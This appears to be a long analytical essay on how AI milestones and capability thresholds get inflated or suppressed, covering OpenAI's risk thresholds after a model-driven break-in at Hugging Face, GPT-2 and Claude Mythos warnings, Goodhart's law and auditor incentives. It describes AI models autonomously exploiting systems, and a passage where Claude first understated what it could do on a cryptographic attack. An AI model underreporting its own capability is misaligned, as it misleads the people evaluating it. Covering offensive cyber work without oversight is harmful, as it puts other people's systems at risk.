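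Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard. A spokesperson did not answer the question, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after the company finished its review.

A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough for the first definition. The second definition seems closer to what happened, although OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not well protected or that the attack was not new.

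Two weeks later, OpenAI volunteered in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a different model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. The post adds that OpenAI had assessed its previous models as High, and it names Sol but not the unreleased model that took part in the attack.

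The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI was not hiding every dangerous result, since the company also delayed its own work. It paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the thresholds. There are good reasons to rewrite a policy that dates mostly from 2023, and OpenAI presented the changes as a tightening. But a developer that can redraw a threshold just as its models reach it has another opportunity to understate their capabilities, and outsiders would have to compare the old and new wording to find out whether it had.

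### What clustering below a threshold can show

Investigators can sometimes detect avoidance without internal emails. If many companies hold back to escape a rule, an unusually large number will end up just below its threshold. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found this pattern in France, where firms with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties.

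The researchers used tax records for about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on manufacturing. In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, and plotting both on logarithmic scales gives close to a straight line. The French line has a bulge just below 50 workers, then a valley with fewer firms than expected, then a second straight section parallel to the first but lower. The United States had no such bulge at 50. From the drop between the two sections, the researchers estimated that the rules cost French firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

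The comparison with the United States helps because firms might bunch at some size for reasons unrelated to the law. The pattern shows that the rule changed the behaviour of firms as a group, but it cannot identify which firms held back, because a firm with 49 workers may not need any more.

Poor measurement can also hide the pattern. The bulge in the tax records starts at about 46 workers instead of 49, partly because different French laws count workers in slightly different ways. Garicano and his colleagues also simulated less accurate records of firm size. The bulge was still visible with typical errors of about 15 percent, but it was almost impossible to see when the recorded sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

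That is a serious problem for using this method on AI models. Many developers do not publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to guess at the training computation and could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.6. There are also very few models. Suppose that, without a law, we would expect four new models a year to fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP, and we find seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more about 11 percent of the time, so this would be weak evidence of avoidance. If we expected 400 and found 700, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

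The method would work better if developers had to report their training computation to a regulator whether or not they crossed the threshold. The regulator could then compare models from before and after the law, or compare developers that sell in Europe with those that do not. It would still have to allow for clusters that form for innocent reasons, because developers like round numbers of parameters and often plan a training run around the chips they have.

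### The pull towards advertising strength

Most developers have a strong reason not to understate the capabilities of what they sell. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card that set off the dispute in California begins by calling the model the most capable of its kind to date. If a developer told regulators its model was ordinary while telling customers it was the best in the world, any journalist could find the contradiction.

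The 2022 chip rule defines a chip's performance as the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so Nvidia could not report a low figure to the government without giving its customers the same one. The 2023 rule also considers whether a company markets a chip for data centres. Rules based on training computation lack this safeguard, because customers rarely ask how many operations went into a model, and a developer can advertise its test scores without publishing the computation figure that the law uses.

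The French study also suggests which developers are most likely to stay below a threshold. In its model, a firm stays at 49 workers only if it would otherwise have been slightly larger. More productive firms accept the rules and grow, because staying small would cost them more than complying. Similarly, a developer planning to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well trim it to stay under the European threshold. But a leading developer is very unlikely to make its main product several times smaller to avoid writing safety reports, especially when its rivals will not shrink theirs.

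Leading developers have more to gain from disputing a label such as "Critical", since their own policies may require them to stop work if it applies. The commercial incentive to advertise capability is also weakest for unreleased models. A developer has no customers to impress with a model it uses only for its own research, and it can benefit from that model's abilities without disclosing how capable it is.

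## Whether hype makes real warnings less believed: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A developer can publicize how powerful a model is while withholding the model itself. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote plausible paragraphs of text, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits flaws in software. Both companies said they feared misuse. Many researchers ridiculed OpenAI's warning, and some software experts called Anthropic's warning marketing, even though Anthropic had much better evidence.

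### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts or spam. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

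Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, a phrase OpenAI had not used. The stories all appeared on the same day because OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, The Next Web reported. OpenAI staff later said they were worried about text generators in general and had not been certain that GPT-2 was harmless. Readers were unlikely to notice that distinction, because OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 specifically and gave misuse as the reason.

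Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen results from the large model before any researcher he knew of. Zachary Lipton mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" in a post that Zeus News shared with its readers.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, took the warning more seriously. He had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, and estimated that another group could build an equivalent for roughly $100,000. He therefore thought withholding GPT-2 would give people a couple of months to prepare, and he welcomed that time. But he thought withholding it would not stop a foreign government from running a disinformation campaign, and would keep the model away from small groups that might develop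 defences. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

In May, OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing increasingly large versions and pausing between them to look for harm. The February version was 8 percent of the full size and the May version about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. In August, OpenAI released a version about half the full size and said that misuse of that version could still change the plan. It released the full model in November.

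By then, OpenAI had results from its partners. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size one 6.72 and the quarter-size one 6.07, so going from the half-size model to the full one added little. A centre that studies terrorism showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

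That last finding is only weak evidence against the warning, because most people could not use the full model during those nine months. It is still some evidence, because the half-size version, which was nearly as convincing, had been public since August, and other groups had released larger models. The immediate disaster that the headlines implied had not happened. OpenAI's more modest claim, that text generators would become steadily easier to misuse, would take much longer than nine months to test.

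### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who signed the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding vulnerabilities.

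The developers of the affected software had already fixed those two flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April, but until then the code reveals nothing about its contents. This is a sensible way to prove a discovery without helping attackers, though readers have to take the discovery on trust until Anthropic releases the document.

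Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use, after which customers would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It did not plan a general release. In October, it widened access to its most capable models for security professionals who qualified.

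### What outside testers found

The best early check came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, and estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

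The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that it was not yet known how it would perform against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment.

A month later, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on the first simulation. The second simulation is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before. The institute had also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7, and both Mythos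 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play". But in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he also wrote that people who were panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about the date. He pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, publicly available models. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details.

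Aisle's result and the British one are compatible, because finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, reports that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. The simulations also tested whether a model could complete an attack. Mythos may therefore have been no better than its rivals at finding flaws but considerably better at exploiting them, which was the more dangerous of the two abilities Anthropic claimed for it.

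Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but said that AI tools in general were far better at finding vulnerabilities than traditional ones.

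His experience is good evidence about curl but weaker evidence about Mythos, because other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes to curl in under a year, removing the easier bugs before Mythos arrived. By contrast, the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a list of links about the model, describes a report on Firefox as recording more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

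Anthropic still labeled many ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, though. In November, its free scanning service sent the curl team 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and treated 36 more as ordinary bugs. The team had recently tightened its standards for what counts as a vulnerability.

### HAWK and the attacks of autumn 2026

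In July, Anthropic published a result from Mythos Preview that outsiders could check completely. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that roughly halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in powers of two, so halving it cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

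The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with organisation. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme on July 29, a day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). Their confirmation is persuasive because they had a strong reason to look for a mistake.

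Anthropic published a second attack at the same time, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude first said that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and kept looking for easier targets until a researcher told it to aim for something worth publishing. A tester who accepted that first answer would have badly underestimated the model.

Mythos found a weakness in HAWK that specialists had missed, but this does not confirm that releasing the model in April would have endangered hospitals or banks. Nobody was using HAWK, its larger keys remained impractical to break, and public review exists to catch such weaknesses. People had found worse ones without AI's help, including one that let them break SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of the same effort, in an hour on a laptop.

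On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

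Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread to people who would not use them safely, and the agency's finding supports that forecast. It gives less support to the idea that Mythos itself was the danger. A novice in Addis Ababa had already broken into at least fourteen companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex, according to the blog flyingpenguin, so attackers did not need a withheld model. The lack of new kinds of attack is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what would have happened if Mythos had been on general sale. Perhaps Anthropic had exaggerated, or perhaps the restricted release gave companies time to fix the flaws that a stronger model would have exploited.

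### Why a warning can advertise

When an AI company warns that its model can break into servers, it is describing an ability that customers want. A bank's security team needs a tool that finds holes in the bank's systems, and the most frightening model is probably the best one for the job. This differs from a carmaker's warning about faulty brakes, which hurts sales because the danger is a defect. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 also described an ability that customers would want. Its 2019 post listed writing assistants among the benefits of language models a few lines before listing fake news as a misuse, and the section on withholding the model ended with an invitation to apply for a job.

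OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the Mythos launch to building a bomb, then selling chosen customers a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman sells a competing product, and he conceded some of the safety concerns were real. Within days, OpenAI restricted a model on similar grounds, which Schneier attributed to envy of Anthropic's press coverage.

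In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's most extravagant claims about its product and turns them from promises into threats. A journalist who writes that Mythos could bring down the banking system is repeating Anthropic's sales material as a warning. Vinsel argues that criti-hype makes the product seem more powerful than anyone has shown it to be, and draws attention away from duller problems that already exist.

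This is a convincing criticism of reporters who don't check claims, and Schneier made much the same complaint about coverage of Mythos. But it doesn't show whether a particular warning is true. Anthropic would have benefited from its announcement whether or not Mythos was dangerous, so the benefit isn't evidence either way. The answer to criti-hype is to find a tester who gains nothing from the result. The AI Security Institute came fairly close, although a body that exists to study AI risks has some interest in finding them. Its report was also more precise than the headlines or the jokes, since it specified the kind of network Mythos could take over and the kind nobody had tested it on.

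### What a record of false alarms does to a warning

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a danger is real once a source has warned about it. Let *p* be the chance a reader gave it beforehand, *h* the chance that the source warns when a danger is real, and *f* the chance that it warns when there is none. The new chance is

(*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a reader thinks one withheld model in ten is dangerous. An excitable source and a careful source each warn about 90 percent of the dangerous models, but the excitable source also warns about 60 percent of the harmless ones, and the careful source about only 10 percent. These numbers are invented. The table applies them to 1,000 withheld models, of which 100 are dangerous.

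| | Excitable source | Careful source |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous models | 90 | 90 |
| Warnings about harmless models | 540 | 90 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 14% | 50% |
| Chance of danger if the source says nothing | 2.7% | 1.2% |

Both sources catch the same dangers, but a warning from the careful one does far more to raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real. A warning from the excitable one raises it only from 10 percent to 14.

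This matters when precautions cost money. If preparing costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $4 million, it is worth doing only when the chance of danger is above 25 percent. The reader should then act on the careful source's warnings and ignore the excitable source's, including the 90 that are right. This happens without anyone being stupid or cynical, because the reader cannot tell the excitable source's true warnings from its false ones.

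An outside test can restore much of a warning's credibility. Suppose a tester confirms 80 percent of the real dangers and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the false ones, and that the tester's mistakes are unrelated to the source's. Of the excitable source's 630 warnings, the tester would confirm 72 real ones and 54 false ones, so a confirmed warning would be right 57 percent of the time. Even a reader who completely distrusted Anthropic in April had good reason to change their mind after the British results.

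Choosing numbers for the formula is much harder for a real company. OpenAI and Anthropic have each issued only a few prominent warnings, and people disagree about which were false. GPT-2 counts as a false alarm if the warning was that this model would cause havoc, but not if it was that machines would soon write convincing propaganda. Readers also have to decide whose record to count. Someone who lumps security warnings together with Watson's cancer project and executives' announcements of AGI will judge the whole industry very unreliable, and then discount careful warnings from people who never made any of those claims.

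### False alarms about the weather

Weather forecasters have a much longer record of warnings than AI companies. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates for tornado warnings, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlling for other factors that affect casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. This is probably because residents there had learned to ignore warnings, though casualty records can't show what each person was thinking.

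LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the idea directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare, presumably because a system that almost never gives a false alarm misses some real frosts. Reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

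These studies support the cry-wolf effect, but the experiment suggests that small changes in the error rate make little difference to it. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to AI. Residents hear many tornado warnings from one agency that has nothing to sell, and can tell within the hour whether a tornado arrived, whereas AI warnings are rare, come from competing companies, and may concern harms that take years to appear. Withholding a model also removes some of the evidence that would show whether the warning was right. The finding about probabilities is probably the most applicable to AI, because it depends less on repeated warnings. Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in 2026 gave a probability for the harm it feared when it announced its model.

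There is little direct evidence from AI, and it points both ways. Within a day of the Mythos launch, surprisetalk (2026) reposted *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* on a forum, where a commenter called years of overhyping "tiresome". But many reporters believed Anthropic completely, some of the largest companies in the world joined its project, and a government tested the model within days. None of this would have happened if GPT-2 had made everyone dismiss such warnings.

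### Hype cycles

Disappointment can also hurt a whole field. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British body that funded science and reported that the field had fallen far short of its researchers' promises. The government then cut support for AI at most British universities, and even researchers who had promised nothing extravagant lost funding.

The consultancy Gartner turned this kind of story into a general curve, on which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and then slowly recover. The evidence for the curve is weak. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and found that only a handful of technologies had moved along the curve roughly as drawn, and that many appeared on the charts once and never again. So if AI falls out of fashion, people cannot use the curve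 to predict a recovery or to conclude that the earlier claims were false.

In the autumn of 2026, technology share prices were a poor measure of AI's abilities. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Investors were worried about financing, the return on spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to Reuters. Also in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Share prices can fall while AI improves because they depend on future profits, and an AI company can overpay for chips while its models improve quickly.

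### Changing a forecast in both directions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating AI research within a few years. Many people took the title as a prediction that the group would have to defend. At the end of 2025, the group instead published a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

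In November 2026, the forecast reversed and moved sharply earlier. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

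Critics can fairly say that a forecast that moves by years within months was never very precise. Short dates also bring a forecasting group attention, so the latest change deserves the same suspicion as a company's announcement. But a group that only wanted to alarm people would not have published the later dates in 2025. This group gave probabilities, said what would count as the milestone, and explained which evidence had changed its mind, so readers can disagree with one step without accepting or rejecting the whole warning. The main evidence in November was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at a single laboratory. If that estimate is wrong, the 2027 date loses much of its support.

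## Which milestones resist inflation and suppression

Few outsiders can check how much AI is speeding up research inside a laboratory, so people who plan around forecasts like the AI Futures Project's also need milestones that outsiders can verify. The main milestones differ widely in how well anyone could verify them.

| Case | Who declared it | Who stood to gain | What was checked | Who checked | Set-up fixed beforehand? | How it failed or held |
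|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Organisers | Organisers and developers | Votes after short chats | 30 judges | Yes, from a misreading of Turing | Failed: low pass mark |
| Watson in cancer care | IBM and the hospital | IBM | Only quiz skill | Nobody, for medicine | No | Failed: never in use |
| AGI clause, 2019–2025 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | Directors' good faith | A judge, if Microsoft sued | Vague definition only | Never used |
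| "Sufficient AGI" | OpenAI | OpenAI | Ability to earn about $100 billion | Microsoft | Partly | Never used |
| AGI panel, 2025–2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether a system was AGI | Independent experts | Terms secret | No known verdict |
| Auris's robots | US regulator, for clearances | Auris's shareholders if met, J&J if missed | Clearances and sales | Regulator, then courts | Yes | J&J avoided paying until it lost in court |
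| "PhD-level" GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Science questions and work tasks | Mostly OpenAI | No | Claim outgrew the evidence |
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | OpenAI's president | OpenAI | Nothing specific | Nobody | No | Too vague to fail |
| ARC-AGI-2 contests | ARC Prize Foundation | Winners and foundation | Hidden puzzles | Foundation | Yes | Held, for a narrow skill |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI and the foundation | OpenAI | Hidden games | Foundation | Yes, with two harnesses | Both scores held, but OpenAI advertised one |
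| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Meta | Meta | Visitors' votes | LMArena | Yes, except the choice of variant | Failed: public version ranked far lower |
| o3 on FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mathematics problems | OpenAI | Problems only | Released model scored much lower |
| Ten Erdős problems | OpenAI executive | OpenAI | Whether they had been open | Thomas Bloom, afterwards | No | Failed within days |
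| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Anthropic | Every step of the proof | Lean and volunteers | Yes | Held |
| Nvidia's China chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Chip specifications | US government | Yes | Obeyed the rule, defeated its purpose |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI | Risk thresholds | OpenAI | Yes, in disputed wording | Unresolved |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic | Simulated attacks | UK AI Security Institute | Yes, by the tester | Held for weakly defended networks |

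The Riemann proof and the ARC contests resisted inflation and suppression best. In both, people had defined the question before anyone had an answer, and someone other than the winner checked the result. Fixing the rules early was not enough by itself. The organisers of Goostman's contest and the American officials who limited chip exports also did so, but their rules measured the wrong thing.

These cases are better evidence about inflation than about suppression, because nobody outside a company can list an ability it has successfully hidden. Outsiders know what J&J's executives wrote about the Auris payments only because the shareholders sued.

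### Rating eight kinds of milestone

A milestone can be hard to fake but easy to hide, so the two ratings below are separate. They are rough judgments based on the cases.

| Kind of milestone | Resists inflation | Resists suppression | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Weakly | Weakly | The speaker picks the definition and the date |
| Expert panel | Moderately | Weakly | It usually waits for a declaration |
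| Audited profit | Strongly | Moderately | It comes late and measures business success |
| Compute threshold | Moderately | Moderately | The developer does the counting |
| Public leaderboard | Weakly | Weakly | Developers choose which models and scores to show |
| Hidden test with a standard harness | Strongly | Moderately if the model is public, otherwise weakly | It covers a narrow skill and can understate it |
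| Machine-checked proof | Very strongly | Weakly | Its owner can keep it private |
| Observed effects in the world | Moderately | Strongly | They come late and have several possible causes |

The rating for compute averages two situations. A developer close to a legal threshold has some room to count its compute in a way that puts it below the line, but one that is ten times over would have trouble hiding the chips and electricity. Developers have little reason to exaggerate their compute, but a large training run can still produce a disappointing model.

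Profit is harder to hide than a test score because public companies have to report it. A developer can still legally keep its profit low by using its best model only in-house. Profit's rating for resistance to inflation applies to profit already earned, not to a forecast like the one in the "sufficient AGI" test.

The milestones that are easiest to verify are often narrow or late. A proof in Lean is nearly impossible to fake, but it establishes only one theorem, and outsiders learned that OpenAI had a model capable of the Navier–Stokes proof only when OpenAI chose to publish. Effects in the world are harder to suppress, since no company can conceal a wave of cyberattacks on other people's computers, but they are confirmed later. Anthropic gave its warning on April 7, 2026, and Britain's cyber agency reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks on November 24. A bank that waited for the agency's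 report before improving its defences would have lost more than seven months.

### Four ways a measure breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four forms. The distinction is useful because each needs a different response.

Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores, as Meta could with its private variants on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the variants' true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the errors follow another with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of a variant's real lead over the average variant is

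measured lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true differences between variants (τ) and the measurement noise (σ) both have a standard deviation of 11 points, a variant that measures 30 points above average is probably only 15 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to beat, because a reader can make that correction. But the reader has to know how much the variants really differ. The scores of unreleased variants would help show this, but they stayed private.

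In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that misreads winds stronger than it was built for. Calling a model "PhD-level" raises a similar problem. People who do well on GPQA's science questions can usually also plan an experiment, but nobody had established that this link held for language models. More questions of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, so somebody had to test the other skills directly.

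Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In the paper's example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, so their scores reveal less about what else they know. The ARC-AGI-2 contests had the same problem, because entrants could train on millions of practice puzzles. Readers can allow for this only if they know how much a system practised.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. One example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. Nvidia's chips for China fit this form, because American officials wanted to limit China's AI and Nvidia wanted to sell chips. A more accurate measure helps only until the other party studies it, so officials have to expect to revise the rule. The forms can overlap. ARC entrants wanted the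 prize money, so their practice puzzles were partly adversarial.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If very large gaps are rare enough, pushing the measure further eventually becomes useless, but if they are more common, it can actively harm the goal. Noise on the Arena creates small gaps, worth a few places in the ranking. The gap is very large when a tiny network scores 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and can do nothing else.

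### What happens when the checker's incentives change

Most of the checkers in these cases depended on the people they checked. Other industries have better evidence on how much this dependence matters. For example, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

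Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

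The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half the plants, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

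To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the engineers also took readings at some of the other plants. Auditors had reported 7 percent of plants there over the limit for dust and soot, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5 percent under the new one.

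Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although other evidence suggested that paying for accuracy helped. Soot is also easier to measure than general intelligence, because the engineers had an agreed method for repeating each reading and no such method exists for AGI. The findings probably apply best to narrow AI tests that a second tester can rerun.

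Evidence on bond ratings is less clear. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already switched in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P was stricter than Moody's before its own switch, but the difference disappeared afterward. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

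The higher ratings from agencies paid by issuers may have reflected better information rather than bias. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), ratings paid for by investors can also be biased, towards what those investors would like to hear. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that neither model was consistently stricter or more accurate.

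The two bodies of evidence are compatible because S&P's switch changed only who paid, while the Gujarat experiment also changed who chose the auditor and added a second measurement. Shifting Arena's fees from developers to another payer might therefore achieve little unless somebody also reran its evaluations.

### Six remedies and what state law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with "catastrophic risk", roughly a danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. They don't regulate claims of AGI. The table compares what they require of large developers with six possible remedies.

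| Remedy | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms fixed in advance | Developer publishes its own risk thresholds and can change them | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Disclosure of all attempts | Summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same |
| Neutral administration | No | No | Yearly audit from 2028, by an auditor the developer hires |
| Outsiders' right to start a review | No, but the public can report incidents | Same | Same |
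| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for risk staff | None in the act | Yes, mainly for risk staff |
| Several milestones with different beneficiaries | No | No | No |

Fixing the terms in advance prevents a developer from choosing a definition to suit its result, and it worked for the Riemann hypothesis. The main objection is that fixed terms go out of date. Auris's shareholders lost a $400 million milestone because the contract specified one kind of clearance and the regulator required another. A contract can allow for this by specifying who may amend the terms and how. The laws leave amendments to the developer. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This seems to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

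If developers disclosed every attempt, readers could correct for lucky scores, such as the highest among Meta's 27 variants, and could see that OpenAI had tried six Millennium problems when it announced one solution. But it is hard to define an attempt. Developers test models constantly during training, and a developer required to report "evaluations" can describe the tests it leaves out as debugging. Lawmakers have required much less than full disclosure. Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and may redact trade secrets.

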